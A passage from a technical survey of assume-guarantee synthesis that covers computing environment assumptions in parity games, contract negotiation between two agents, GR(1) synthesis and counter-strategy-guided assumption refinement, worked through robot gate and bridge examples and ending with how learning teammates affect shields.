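- It is implementable if the other player can obey it from every vertex, whatever the agent does.
- It is permissive if every play that satisfies the agent's goal also obeys it.

Checking whether an arbitrary temporal formula is implementable, meaning that the environment can realize it, is 2EXPTIME-complete according to *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*. Anand, Mallik and colleagues avoid this check by building assumptions from templates that restrict only the other player's edges. In the table, e is an edge, H is a set of edges, src(H) is the set of vertices where they start, and FG means "from some point on, always".

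| Template | What the other player must do | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | never take e | G ¬e |
| Co-liveness | take e only finitely often | FG ¬e |
| Live group | take some edge of H infinitely often if the play visits src(H) infinitely often | GF src(H) → GF H |
| Conditional live group | obey a live group if the play visits the set R infinitely often | GF R → (GF src(H) → GF H) |

A fair edge, as Chatterjee and colleagues define it, is a live group with only one edge. Larger groups let the other player choose among several ways of helping.

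Combinations of these templates are enough for every parity objective, and any temporal-logic goal can be translated into a parity objective. In a parity objective, each vertex has a number, and a play is winning if the highest number it visits infinitely often is even. For a graph with n vertices, the algorithm takes time proportional to n⁴ in the worst case. It avoids the NP-hard step because it does not look for a smallest assumption.

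### Six vertices worked by hand

Suppose robot 1 collects parts from a bench behind two gates that robot 2 operates. The robots take turns as follows:

| Vertex | Who chooses | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|
| a: robot 1 is in the corridor | robot 1 | a (stay), b |
| b: robot 1 is at the gates | robot 2 | b (keep both shut), l (open left), r (open right), c (drive into robot 1) |
| l: robot 1 is in the left passage | robot 1 | g |
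| r: robot 1 is in the right passage | robot 1 | g |
| g: robot 1 is at the bench | robot 1 | a |
| c: the robots have collided | neither | c |

Robot 1's goal is GF g. It cannot win alone from a, because robot 2 can keep the gates shut forever. Below, bl denotes the edge from b to l, and the other edges are named the same way. The algorithm has three stages.

First it computes the cooperative winning region, which is {a, b, l, r, g}. The region excludes c because robot 1 can't reach the bench from there, whatever the two robots do. The only edge of robot 2 that leaves the region is bc, so bc gets a safety template.

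Next, it works backwards from g. Robot 1 can reach g from l and r without help. Robot 2 can move from b into the set {g, l, r}, so one act of cooperation at b is enough. The edges from b into that set, bl and br, form a live group.

Finally, robot 1 can move from a to b without help, so a adds no request. The algorithm has now covered the whole region, and the assumption is

Ψ₁ = G ¬bc ∧ (GF b → GF (bl ∨ br))

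In words, robot 2 never drives into robot 1, and if robot 1 is at the gates infinitely often, robot 2 opens one of them infinitely often.

The assumption is sufficient, because robot 1 can always leave a and robot 2 must then let it through again and again. It is implementable, because every edge in it belongs to robot 2. It is also permissive, because a play that visits the bench infinitely often never takes bc and must pass through a gate infinitely often, since there is no other way to the bench.

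At every step of the second stage, the algorithm first adds all the vertices from which robot 1 can make progress by itself, and only then looks for vertices where it needs help from robot 2. If the algorithm added vertices one edge at a time regardless of who controls them, the resulting assumption could require help at vertices from which the play would reach the goal anyway. Anand, Mallik and colleagues show with a small example that such an assumption is not permissive.

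On the same graph, the removal procedure of Chatterjee and colleagues leaves a single fair edge. If it tries to remove br first, it keeps bl. Otherwise it may keep br instead. Either edge is sufficient, but assuming that bl is fair excludes every play in which robot 2 always opens the right gate, even though those plays work equally well for robot 1.

Anand, Mallik and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with GIST, an earlier tool based on fair edges, on 230 parity games from a synthesis competition. The original GIST was no longer available, so they wrote their own version and changed its stopping rule, which they say made it faster. SImPA was faster on every game, with a mean of 64.8 seconds against GIST's 1,079. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption on 20, because for some goals no combination of forbidden and fair edges is enough.

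They also tried SImPA on a system that shares one resource between two clients. Experts had written an assumption by hand that forbids clients to withdraw a request before the system grants it. SImPA took 0.01 seconds to find an assumption that restricts the clients less, because it only requires them to make certain moves eventually. For specifications in the GR(1) fragment, designers can also derive assumptions from counter-strategies, which the next section covers.

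### Negotiating when both agents have goals

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, compute contracts through a negotiation between two components. In their running example, two robots in a pen factory collect raw material from the same cell. If robot 2 parks there forever, robot 1 can never collect anything, so robot 1 requests that robot 2 always eventually leave. This request becomes an obligation only if robot 2 can meet it as well as its own goal. Robot 2 therefore plans for its goal with the request as an added constraint, and may make requests of robot 1 in turn. In the outcome the paper describes, robot 1 enters the shared cell only when robot 2 grants access, and each robot gets its turn.

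In each round, each agent computes a pair of templates from its own goal. The first is a request to the other agent, and the second restricts the agent's own edges. If both agents follow the pair, the agent that computed it reaches its goal. The agents then exchange requests. The pairs are compatible if each agent has a strategy that follows both its own restrictions and the other's request. If the pairs are not compatible, the agents tighten their goals and start another round.

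A compatible outcome gives each agent i a new specification, made up of the guarantee Gᵢ that the other agent requested, its own assumption Aᵢ and its original goal Φᵢ:

Gᵢ ∧ (Aᵢ → Φᵢ)

In the usual form, Aᵢ → (Gᵢ ∧ Φᵢ), an agent must meet its guarantee only while its assumption holds. For liveness goals, two such agents can each wait for the other, as the copying components did. In the new form, each agent must meet its guarantee unconditionally. Each guarantee then satisfies the other agent's assumption, so both goals follow without a circular argument. The drawback is that each agent must be able to meet its guarantee whatever the other does.

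To see how the rounds work in the gate example, suppose robot 2 must eventually stop using the left gate for good, because the left passage crosses its work area. This goal is written FG ¬l.

In round 1, robot 1 requests Ψ₁ and restricts itself to leaving the corridor infinitely often if it is there infinitely often. Robot 2 needs nothing from robot 1 and restricts itself to taking bl only finitely often. Robot 2 can meet both its own restriction and Ψ₁ by opening the right gate, so the templates are compatible and the negotiation ends. If robot 1 had requested the single fair edge bl, the two would have conflicted unnecessarily.

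Now suppose robot 2's goal is to stop using both gates, FG ¬(l ∨ r), and a new service road lets robot 1 drive directly from a to g.

- In round 1, robot 1's request is still Ψ₁. Although it could take the service road from a, it depends on robot 2 once it is at the gates. Robot 2 restricts itself to taking bl and br only finitely often. If the play visits b infinitely often, robot 2 cannot take one of these edges infinitely often and both of them only finitely often.
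- In round 2, both agents add FG ¬b to their goals, so that the play eventually stays away from the gates. Robot 1 now restricts itself to going to the gates only finitely often and to taking the service road infinitely often. It requests that robot 2 never take bc and keep the gates shut only finitely often. Robot 2 requests that robot 1 go to the gates only finitely often, which robot 1 already intends. The templates are compatible.

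The added goal excludes no joint solution. A play that visits both the gates and the bench infinitely often would violate robot 2's goal, which forbids passing through a gate infinitely often. Without the service road, round 2 would leave robot 1 unable to reach the bench infinitely often, so the cooperative winning region would be empty and the negotiation would correctly end without a contract.

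Anand, Nayak and Schmuck claim that their negotiation always terminates, that every contract it returns is correct, and that it returns one whenever the two agents could reach both goals together. They also say that the contract allows every play that satisfies both goals. Each agent can then independently choose any strategy that follows its templates. They report that their tool, CoSMo, performs better than the leading existing tool on a set of robot motion-planning problems.

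Earlier methods lacked this completeness. Majumdar, Mallik, Schmuck and Zufferey's *Assume-Guarantee Distributed Synthesis* (2020) is limited to safety assumptions, as Anand, Mallik and colleagues note. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck argue that a method limited to safety contracts misses some solutions when the goals include liveness. In the gate example, a safety promise would have to set a fixed limit on how long robot 2 may keep robot 1 waiting, and any such limit excludes some acceptable plays.

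*Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021) presents another method, which needs no repeated rounds. Each process may assume only what the other processes already guarantee, so every assumption has a process that meets it.

Running time is polynomial in the size of the game graph, but each vertex of that graph gives the positions of both robots. The agents keep their goals private and do most of the computation separately, though each still works on this joint state space. The theorems cover only two players.

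### From controllers to shields

Of these procedures, only enumeration comes from work on shields. The others produce controllers, or assumptions for synthesizing them.

| | Enumerate and certify | Assumption from a lost game | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | team specification, alphabets, environment model, search limits | game graph, one agent's goal | game graph, a goal for each of two agents |
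| Output | certified contracts with action masks | restriction on the other player's edges | two compatible sets of templates |
| Cost | one joint game per candidate, with exponentially many candidates in the number of agents | up to n⁴ for n vertices | polynomial in the number of vertices |
| If no contract results | the limits or alphabets may be too narrow | the players could not win even together | the two goals are incompatible |

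The entries for a lost game describe the method of Anand, Mallik and colleagues. The 2008 method uses only forbidden and fair edges, so its search can fail even when the players could win together.

An action mask can enforce a safety template directly by blocking the forbidden edge. In the gate example, robot 2's shield can block the edge bc. The shield cannot enforce the live group, which is a liveness promise, unless the designer adds a deadline, and the promise is then no longer permissive. This problem does not arise if the team's specification contains only safety properties, because the computed assumption then consists entirely of forbidden edges, which the algorithm finds in time proportional to n².

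Simultaneous moves are a harder obstacle. The game-based methods require players to take turns, so every edge belongs to one of them. In the 0/1 example, both agents choose at once and neither controls the step to (1,1). If a designer modeled agent 1 as choosing first, the computed assumption would be that agent 2 never picks 1 after agent 1 has picked 1. This assumption is sufficient, implementable and permissive in the turn-based game, but no local shield can enforce it in the real environment because agent 2 cannot see agent 1's choice in time.

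Anand, Nayak and Schmuck say that agents with partial observation can follow the templates as long as their observations contain the necessary information about the other agent, but they don't treat this case formally. In this example that information is missing, so the designer has to strengthen the promise to "agent 2 never picks 1", which also rules out the safe outcome (0,1). The search by Adalat and colleagues handles such cases correctly because it tests each contract in a game where the agents move simultaneously and have independent masks.

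## Solving GR(1) specifications and refining their environment assumptions

A designer can also write the specification in GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of linear temporal logic with a comparatively efficient synthesis algorithm. If a GR(1) specification is unrealizable, a tool can compute a counter-strategy, which is an environment strategy that defeats every system strategy. A program can then derive a missing assumption from the counter-strategy.

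### The parts of a GR(1) specification

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give the standard algorithm. It takes specifications in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system, and both sides have the same three parts:

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF s₁ ∧ … ∧ GF sₙ)

The initial conditions θₑ and θₛ restrict the first state, and the transition rules ρₑ and ρₛ restrict each step from one state to the next. The remaining formulas are justice conditions, each of which must hold infinitely often. In every step the environment moves first, and the system sees that move before it chooses its own.

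Suppose two robots share a bridge that is one cell long. They must never be on it together, and each must cross it infinitely often. Robot 1 is the system and robot 2 is its environment. The variable a is true when robot 1 is on the bridge, and b is true when robot 2 is. To keep the model small, assume a robot always leaves the bridge at the far end, so each stay is one crossing. Robot 1 then crosses infinitely often if it is on the bridge infinitely often and off it infinitely often.

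| Part | Robot 2 (assumptions) | Robot 1 (guarantees) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | ¬b | ¬a |
| Transition rule | G(a → X ¬b) | G ¬(a ∧ b) |
| Justice conditions | none yet | GF a, GF ¬a |

Robot 2's transition rule forbids it from driving onto the bridge while robot 1 is there. Robot 1 has to prevent all other collisions, which it can do because it sees robot 2's move first.

In their game, Bloem and colleagues replace the plain implication with a stricter formula. With H for "at every step so far", its middle part is

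θₑ → G(H ρₑ → ρₛ)

Robot 1 must therefore obey its transition rule as long as robot 2 has obeyed its own, including in robot 2's latest move. This is the intermediate condition of Abadi and Lamport, in which a guarantee holds at least as long as the assumption. A plain implication still joins the justice conditions, so the loophole described earlier still applies to them.

The GR(1) form also limits what a designer can assume. "Robot 2 leaves the bridge infinitely often if robot 1 waits infinitely often" has the shape GF p → GF q, which does not fit the form. The live-group templates in the previous section have the same shape. The slightly different assumption "whenever robot 1 waits, robot 2 later leaves" does fit, because the designer can extend the state with a deterministic automaton that tracks whether robot 2 has yet to leave after a wait.

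### Three nested fixed points

The algorithm uses one basic operation. For a set S of states, Cpre(S) contains the states from which the system can force the next state to be in S, whatever legal move the environment makes. The safety game at the start needed only one greatest fixed point of this operation, because the system only had to avoid bad states. Justice conditions require three, one inside another:

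Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (sⱼ ∧ Cpre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Cpre(Y) ∨ (¬eᵢ ∧ Cpre(X)) ]

Here ν marks a greatest fixed point, as in the safety game, and μ marks a least fixed point, which the algorithm computes by starting with no states and adding some. The symbol ⋁ᵢ denotes the union over the environment's justice conditions. There is one equation for each goal sⱼ, with s₁ following sₙ, and the algorithm computes the greatest sets Zⱼ that solve all the equations.

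- The inner fixed point, X, handles waiting. It adds states in which the system can wait while eᵢ is false. If the wait lasts forever, the environment has broken its assumption GF eᵢ. If the wait ends, the play is in a state from which the system can make progress.
- The middle fixed point, Y, handles progress towards the current goal. It grows outward from the goal in layers, and the system always tries to move to a lower layer. There are finitely many layers, so the system reaches the goal unless it waits forever.
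- The outer fixed point, Z, handles repetition. A state that satisfies sⱼ counts as a success only if the system can go on from there to the next goal, so the algorithm discards goal states that are dead ends.

The resulting controller stores its current goal, moves through the layers towards it, then switches to the next goal. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), which the next section covers, uses the same winning region as an action mask.

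For N states, m assumptions and n goals, the algorithm of Bloem and colleagues takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps. Each symbolic step applies an operation such as Cpre to a whole set of states at once. A direct implementation of three nested fixed points would take time cubic in N, but starting each inner computation from earlier results instead of from scratch reduces this to quadratic.

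Synthesis for full temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, because a general formula must first be turned into a deterministic automaton that can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. GR(1) avoids this step because the designer supplies the simple pieces directly. The number of states still doubles with every Boolean variable, so each extra variable multiplies the quadratic bound by four. Bloem and colleagues used the method on two modest hardware designs, a buffer from IBM and an arbiter that decides which component may use a chip's shared communication channel, or bus.

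### Robot 1 loses the bridge

The bridge has three safe states: E, in which it is empty, R₁, in which robot 1 is on it, and R₂, in which robot 2 is on it. The rules allow these moves:

| State now | Robot 2's move | Next states robot 1 can choose |
|---|---|---|
| E | stays off | E or R₁ |
| E | drives on | R₂ |
| R₁ | stays off, its only legal move | E or R₁ |
| R₂ | drives off | E or R₁ |
| R₂ | stays on | R₂ |

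Without a justice assumption, waiting does not help robot 1 win, so the inner fixed point adds no states. The algorithm starts with Z = {E, R₁, R₂} and looks for states from which robot 1 can reach its first goal, a. R₁ already satisfies a. Only R₁ remains, because robot 2 can drive on first from E and can stay in R₂.

The algorithm then processes the second goal, ¬a. E and R₂ satisfy it, but they count only if robot 1 can force the play from there back to R₁, and it can't. No goal state remains, so the winning region is empty. Robot 1 would lose even if it started on the bridge, because it has to drive off at some point and robot 2 can then occupy the bridge forever.

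Robot 2's counter-strategy is to drive onto the bridge in the first step and stay there. Written as a machine, it has two states:

q₀ (robot 2 is off the bridge) → q₁ (robot 2 is on the bridge) → q₁ → …

### Turning the counter-strategy into assumptions

An assumption rules out the counter-strategy if every run of the counter-strategy violates it. *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (Li, Dworkin and Seshia, 2011) describes a way to find such assumptions. The designer writes templates, which are temporal formulas with placeholders, and a program fills the placeholders with variables or their negations. If the resulting formula holds on the counter-strategy, the program adds its negation to the assumptions. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables, and most of them may be unrelated to the counter-strategy.

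Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, read the formulas off the counter-strategy instead. Their program treats the machine as a graph and looks for three patterns that hold on all its runs:

- FG p, where p covers every state that lies on a cycle. Every run eventually stays among these states.
- F p, where p covers a smallest set of states that no infinite run can avoid. The program finds such a set by deleting states until the rest of the graph has no cycle that a run could reach.
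- F(p ∧ X q), where p is a set of the second kind and q covers all the states that can come directly after it.

The program then replaces each state with the values that the environment's variables have there, and negates the result. The three patterns become GF ¬p, G ¬p and G(p → X ¬q), all of which fit the GR(1) form. On the two-state machine for the bridge, the procedure gives five candidates:

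| Holds on every run | Candidate assumption | Meaning | Result when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG b | GF ¬b | robot 2 is off the bridge infinitely often | robot 1 wins |
| F b | G ¬b | robot 2 is never on the bridge | robot 1 wins |
| F ¬b | G b | robot 2 is always on the bridge | contradicts the initial condition |
| F(¬b ∧ X b) | G(¬b → X ¬b) | robot 2 never drives on | robot 1 wins |
| F(b ∧ X b) | G(b → X ¬b) | robot 2 drives off after one step | robot 1 wins |

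Each of the four usable candidates makes the specification realizable, but they constrain robot 2 very differently. GF ¬b is the weakest, since each of the others implies it. G ¬b and G(¬b → X ¬b) are equivalent here because robot 2 is not on the bridge at the start, and both would stop it from ever crossing.

### Solving the game again

Adding the assumption GF ¬b changes the result of the inner fixed point, because robot 1 may now wait while robot 2 is on the bridge and ¬b is false. For the goal a, the first layer now contains R₁, where the goal already holds, and R₂. From R₂, either robot 2 stays on the bridge forever, which violates the assumption, or it drives off and robot 1 drives on in the same step.

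The second layer adds E. If robot 2 stays off, robot 1 can drive on, and if robot 2 drives on, the play moves to R₂, which is in the first layer. For the goal ¬a, E and R₂ are added first, then R₁, because robot 1 can always drive off. No state is removed, so all three are winning. The controller drives robot 1 onto the bridge as soon as robot 2's move leaves it free, and off again one step later.

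Like the game-based methods in the previous section, this solution depends on the robots taking turns. If both moved at once, robot 1 could never safely enter an empty bridge, so GF ¬b would be too weak. Robot 2 could then also guarantee, for example, to stay off for one step whenever robot 1 signals at an empty bridge.

### The assumption becomes robot 2's obligation

Robot 1's controller is correct only if robot 2 leaves the bridge infinitely often, so GF ¬b has to move from robot 1's assumptions to robot 2's guarantees. Robot 2 can satisfy this guarantee on its own, since nothing in the model stops it from driving off. The guarantee adds no new requirement, because robot 2's crossing goal already requires it to be off the bridge infinitely often.

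Robot 2 needs something in return. It can enter only when robot 1 is off the bridge, so its specification assumes GF ¬a, which is one of robot 1's guarantees. The justice parts of the two specifications are then:

- Robot 1: GF ¬b → (GF a ∧ GF ¬a)
- Robot 2: GF ¬a → (GF b ∧ GF ¬b)

Each robot relies on the other's liveness guarantee. This kind of mutual reliance failed for the two components that copied each other's bits, but it is sound here because the robots may not share the bridge. Suppose robot 2 stayed on the bridge forever from some point on. Robot 1 would then stay off it, so robot 2's assumption would hold and its guarantee would require it to leave, a contradiction. The same argument applies to robot 1. Both assumptions therefore hold, and both robots cross infinitely often.

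Robot 2 can drive onto the bridge whenever the bridge is empty and drive off one step later. Together with robot 1's controller, this produces the cycle E, R₂, R₁, E, and so on.

For a shield, the better candidate is G(b → X ¬b), which, like the earlier doorway promise, sets a deadline. Robot 2's mask can enforce it by permitting only "drive off" whenever robot 2 is on the bridge.

### How far the search goes

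On the bridge, one added assumption was enough. In general, the assumption may rule out one counter-strategy and leave others. The program of Alur and colleagues therefore runs a loop:

1. Compute a counter-strategy for the current specification.
2. Generate candidate assumptions from its patterns, using variables that the designer selects.
3. Discard a candidate if it contradicts the existing assumptions.
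4. Add each remaining candidate separately and test whether the specification is now realizable.
5. If it is, return the assumptions added so far. If not, repeat the loop for the new specification.

The search is breadth-first, so it tries all single assumptions before any pair. It stops at the first success or when it has tried every refinement up to a depth the designer sets. With c candidates per counter-strategy and a depth of d, it may test c + c² + … + cᵈ refinements. The search is sound because it tests every refinement before returning it, but it is incomplete because a suitable refinement may lie beyond the depth limit, involve variables the designer did not select, or have a form the patterns do not cover.

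Alur and colleagues prove that each of their candidate assumptions is the weakest of its form for the given counter-strategy and variables, but the choice of variables can still make the candidates much stronger. If every run of a counter-strategy reaches a state where c is true and r is false, and the designer selects both variables, the assumption is G(¬c ∨ r), which forbids only that combination. Selecting only c gives G ¬c, which forbids c altogether.

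They tested the method on two specifications, with a depth limit of two. One describes a lift that serves three floors. The lift may move up only if somebody has pressed a button, and the designer adds the requirement that it visit every floor infinitely often. The environment wins by never pressing a button. From this single counter-strategy the program generated three candidates. One was inconsistent, and the other two each solved the problem:

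- GF(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃): somebody presses a button infinitely often.
- G((¬b₁ ∧ ¬b₂ ∧ ¬b₃) → X(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃)): after any step without a pressed button, somebody presses one in the next step.

Alur and colleagues consider the first more reasonable. To find it with the earlier template method, the designer would have to supply a template with three placeholders. That gives eight candidates, and only one fits the counter-strategy.

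The other test used a bus arbiter, a version of the hardware design mentioned above. Alur and colleagues made its specification unrealizable by deleting the assumption that the signal HREADY, which marks the end of a transfer, is high infinitely often. The program recovered this assumption from the first counter-strategy, which had five states and led to five candidates. To list all refinements up to depth two, it processed five counter-strategies, the largest with 25 states, and generated fewer than nine candidates for each.

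Generating candidates took 0.6% of the total computation time for the lift and 28.6% for the arbiter. The rest went to other steps, including solving games and checking consistency. Both specifications are small, and in the arbiter test the missing assumption was known to have one of the three forms. The results show that the loop can work, but not how often it would find a good assumption when nobody knows what is missing.

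### Refinements that ask for too much

Realizability is a poor test of whether an assumption is true, because assuming a contradiction makes any specification realizable. The consistency check excludes contradictory assumptions, as it did for G b on the bridge, but it does not exclude assumptions that the environment could satisfy in principle but will not in practice.

One example in the paper by Alur and colleagues has four signals. The environment controls a request r and a clear signal c. The system controls a grant g and a signal v that marks a grant as valid. The guarantees include these three:

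- G((c ∨ g) → X ¬g): no grant directly after a clear signal or another grant.
- G(c → ¬v): nothing is valid while the clear signal is high.
- GF(g ∧ v): valid grants occur infinitely often.

The environment wins by keeping r and c high forever. The program first tried the assumption GF ¬r, but the environment could still win by keeping c high. At the next level, the program found refinements such as

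G(¬r ∨ ¬c) ∧ G(r ∨ ¬c)

Each half looks harmless. Together they imply G ¬c, so the environment may never use its clear signal. The specification is realizable only because the difficult case can no longer occur, and the guarantee about c has become vacuous. Another refinement was more lenient:

GF ¬r ∧ G(¬c ∨ r) ∧ G(¬r → X ¬c)

A valid grant requires c to be low in the step of the grant and the step before it. This refinement provides two such steps whenever r is low and leaves c unconstrained at other times.

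Similarly, one refinement in the arbiter test implied that a component of the chip never requests the bus after the first step. An arbiter built on this assumption would not have to handle later requests from that component.

In the bridge example, a designer can detect the problem by adding robot 2's goal of being on the bridge infinitely often, GF b. This goal contradicts G ¬b but not GF ¬b. The consistency check of Alur and colleagues does not detect the contradiction because GF b is not among the assumptions in robot 1's specification.

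A refinement can also contain assumptions that it doesn't need. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) attributes this to the search, which builds up a refinement without removing earlier assumptions when a later one is sufficient by itself. In the arbiter test, one refinement combined the HREADY assumption with a restriction on several other signals, although the first alone was enough. For a refinement with k assumptions, a designer can fix this with k more realizability tests, removing each assumption in turn and leaving it out if the specification stays realizable. Unnecessary assumptions matter more in a contract than in a single specification, because another agent has to satisfy them.

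### Asking another component for the assumption

When the environment is another agent, a program can test whether that agent is able to provide what a refinement demands. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Pattern-Based Refinement of Assume-Guarantee Specifications in Reactive Synthesis*, extend the loop to two components. Component 2 cannot meet its specification without an additional assumption ψ about component 1. The program looks for ψ and a guarantee ψ′ that meet three conditions:

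- Component 1 can still meet its specification with ψ′ added to its guarantees.
- Component 2 can meet its specification with ψ added to its assumptions.
- ψ′ implies ψ.

Their example resembles the bridge, with the roles of the robots exchanged. Two robots move in a room of eight cells, and both must visit cell 4 infinitely often without sharing a cell. Robot 1 ignores robot 2, so robot 2 alone has to avoid collisions. Robot 2 loses because robot 1 could drive to cell 4 and stay there. The patterns yield three alternative assumptions: robot 1 is outside cell 4 infinitely often, it never enters cell 4, or it leaves cell 4 after one step.

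In this setting, the other component's goal rules out some unrealistic refinements. For example, the assumption "robot 1 never enters cell 4" would solve robot 2's problem and pass the consistency check, but robot 1 cannot guarantee it because it must visit that cell infinitely often. When the environment is weather or a crowd of pedestrians, the search cannot rule out assumptions this way, so a person has to judge whether they are true.

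Alur and colleagues compare three ways to find the promise, which differ in how much component 2 learns about component 1:

| Information shared | Result in the example | Consequence for later changes |
|---|---|---|
| None about component 1's strategy; candidates come from counter-strategies | robot 1 leaves cell 4 after one step | robot 1 may use any strategy that keeps the promise |
| Selected facts inferred from component 1's strategy | robot 1 is in cell 3 infinitely often | robot 1 must keep visiting cell 3 |
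| The whole strategy, written as transition rules | robot 1 goes from cell 1 to 2, 3 and 4, then alternates between 3 and 4 | robot 1 may not change its route |

They report that more information can make a refinement significantly easier to find, but also ties the components more closely together. The last option is unsuitable for shields because an assumption that fixes a learning agent's whole strategy would either become false or leave the agent nothing to learn. The first option produces promises that resemble the obligations in a contract.

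The method also requires a serial connection, in which component 2 may depend on component 1 but not the reverse, so it covers only acyclic contracts. The bridge example does not fit because each robot needs the other to leave. In *Compositional Synthesis of Reactive Controllers for Multi-Agent Systems*, the same three researchers consider teams whose members may have to cooperate and may see only part of their environment. They also allow for agents outside the team's control, and they tried their approach on robot motion planning.

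### Controllers that stop the environment from keeping its assumptions

Even a reasonable assumption can lead to a bad controller. Suppose the designer of the bridge specification assumes robot 2's entire crossing goal, GF b ∧ GF ¬b, instead of only the half that robot 1 needs. Robot 1 can then drive onto the bridge and park. Robot 2 may not enter while robot 1 is there, so b stays false forever, which violates the assumption GF b. The implication therefore holds, and robot 1 wins even though it never leaves the bridge.

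The standard algorithm permits this. With GF b among the assumptions, its inner fixed point lets robot 1 wait in any state where b is false, including R₁. The fixed point does not distinguish a wait that robot 2 could end from one that robot 1 imposes. As Bloem and colleagues explain, their controller either meets all its goals repeatedly or eventually settles into a strategy under which some liveness assumption fails.

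The system can also win unfairly through the transition rules, because it wins the game if the environment has no legal move left. For example, if robot 2 had to leave the bridge after one step but was not allowed to leave while robot 1 stood at the exit, robot 1 could win by standing there.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that tools do produce controllers that block the environment. Its example is a maze with two rows of three cells, in which only the middle cells connect the rows. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A moving obstacle, which is another robot, must do the same with the other two corners. The designer assumes that the obstacle does so, because it will then keep moving out of the middle cells.

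Majumdar and colleagues gave this problem to the synthesis tool slugs. In the resulting strategy, the robot waits until the obstacle moves to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can never return to that corner, so the assumption about the obstacle fails and the robot no longer has to reach its goals. If the obstacle doesn't start moving immediately, the robot parks in the middle passage instead.

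To rule out such strategies, Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement that they call non-conflictingness. Let L(f) be the set of plays that can occur when the system follows strategy f, let A be the set of plays that satisfy the environment's justice conditions, and let pfx give all the finite beginnings of a set of plays. The strategy must satisfy

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A)

Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets all its justice conditions. Parking on the bridge violates this requirement, because robot 2 can never cross after robot 1 has parked there. Driving on and then off again satisfies it, because robot 2 can enter whenever robot 1 has left.

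A designer cannot get the same effect by adding another temporal formula to the specification. Temporal formulas of the kind used here are evaluated on one trace at a time, but non-conflictingness depends on what else could have happened. If robot 2 never tries to enter, we cannot tell from the trace alone whether it had the chance.

The new algorithm therefore needs an operation that also accounts for moves the environment could make voluntarily. For two sets P and P′, it finds the states from which some move leads into P and the system can force the next state to be in P or P′. In the bridge game, let P contain R₂ and P′ the other two states. E qualifies because robot 2 could drive onto the bridge and every other outcome stays in P′. R₁ does not qualify because robot 1 has to leave before robot 2 can enter.

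The algorithm has four nested fixed points, but its asymptotic running time is the same as with three. Evaluating a formula with d alternating fixed points takes on the order of N^⌈d/2⌉ steps for N states, and the exponent is 2 for both d = 3 and d = 4. In the maze, the algorithm produced the intended strategy, in which the robot waits for the obstacle to pass, uses the free middle cells, and lets the obstacle reach its corners.

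Both the assumptions and the guarantees hold, provided that the environment meets its justice conditions whenever the system allows it to. Robot 2 could still break GF b by never trying to enter, and robot 1 would then have no obligations under the justice part of its specification. Majumdar and colleagues consider this a weaker requirement than that of Brenguier and colleagues, who assume that the other agents play admissible strategies. Majumdar and colleagues also need to solve only one synthesis problem instead of two, but the method based on admissible strategies handles a wider class of specifications.

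The bridge also has a simpler repair. Robot 1 needs only GF ¬b, and it cannot make that assumption fail, because robot 2 can always drive off. The role-swapping test described earlier accepts GF ¬b and rejects GF b. This repair does not carry over directly to the maze, where neither robot can reach its corners if the other stays put.

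## Keeping GR(1) assumptions valid when agents learn

In the bridge example, robot 1's guarantees depend on assumptions about robot 2. If robot 2 learns, its behaviour keeps changing, so its past behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do next. Learning affects the three parts of a GR(1) assumption differently.

| Part of the assumption | On the bridge | What can make it true | Can a finite run refute it? |
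|---|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | robot 2 starts off the bridge | the program that resets each episode | yes, in the first state |
| Transition rule | robot 2 doesn't drive on while robot 1 is there | robot 2's action mask | yes, in a single step |
| Justice condition | robot 2 is off the bridge infinitely often | robot 2's policy, or a shield that enforces liveness | no |

### Transition rules and teammates without a shield

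Robot 2's shield enforces the transition rule G(a → X ¬b) whatever robot 2 learns, because its mask omits "drive on" whenever robot 1 is on the bridge. Robot 1 can also check the rule at runtime. *INPROVF* (2025), a paper on repairing robot controllers, defines a violation as a triple of the environment's variables before a step, the system's variables before it, and the environment's variables after it. In the bridge example, the triple "b false, a true, then b true" is a violation. It also shows whose variable changed, which matters when several teammates make up the environment.

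Some teammates, such as a human-driven vehicle or another company's robot, have no shield. The soundness theorem of Adalat and colleagues requires every agent to choose from its mask at every step, so it doesn't apply if even one teammate is unshielded. A designer can move that teammate into the environment model, count everything it might do as a possible outcome, and certify a contract among the remaining agents. The theorem then applies, but the masks become more restrictive. Robot 1 could never enter the bridge, because an unshielded robot 2 might follow it.

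The other option is to keep the assumption and monitor it. Under the GR(1) rules described earlier, robot 1 has no obligations once the assumption is violated. On the bridge, the violation is the collision, so a monitor would report it too late. A better assumption would be that robot 2 stops at a line one cell before the bridge while robot 1 is on it. If robot 2 crosses the line, robot 1 still has one step to drive off the bridge.

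### Justice conditions that hold only during training

The assumption GF ¬b means that robot 2 is off the bridge infinitely often. As a liveness property, it has no bad prefix, so no episode can refute it, and none can confirm it either.

Exploration makes the assumption look more reliable than it is. Suppose robot 2 earns a reward for every step it spends on the bridge and learns that staying is best. During training it still explores. With probability ε it picks one of its two actions, "stay" and "drive off", at random, so it leaves with probability ε/2 per step. The probability that it is still there after k steps is

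(1 − ε/2)ᵏ

This tends to 0 if ε is constant, so with probability 1 every stay ends and GF ¬b holds. In one experiment, Georgescu and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 during training. At 0.05, robot 2 would still leave after 40 steps on average, so the training data would not show that it drives onto the bridge and never leaves once the developer switches exploration off. Robot 1 then never crosses again.

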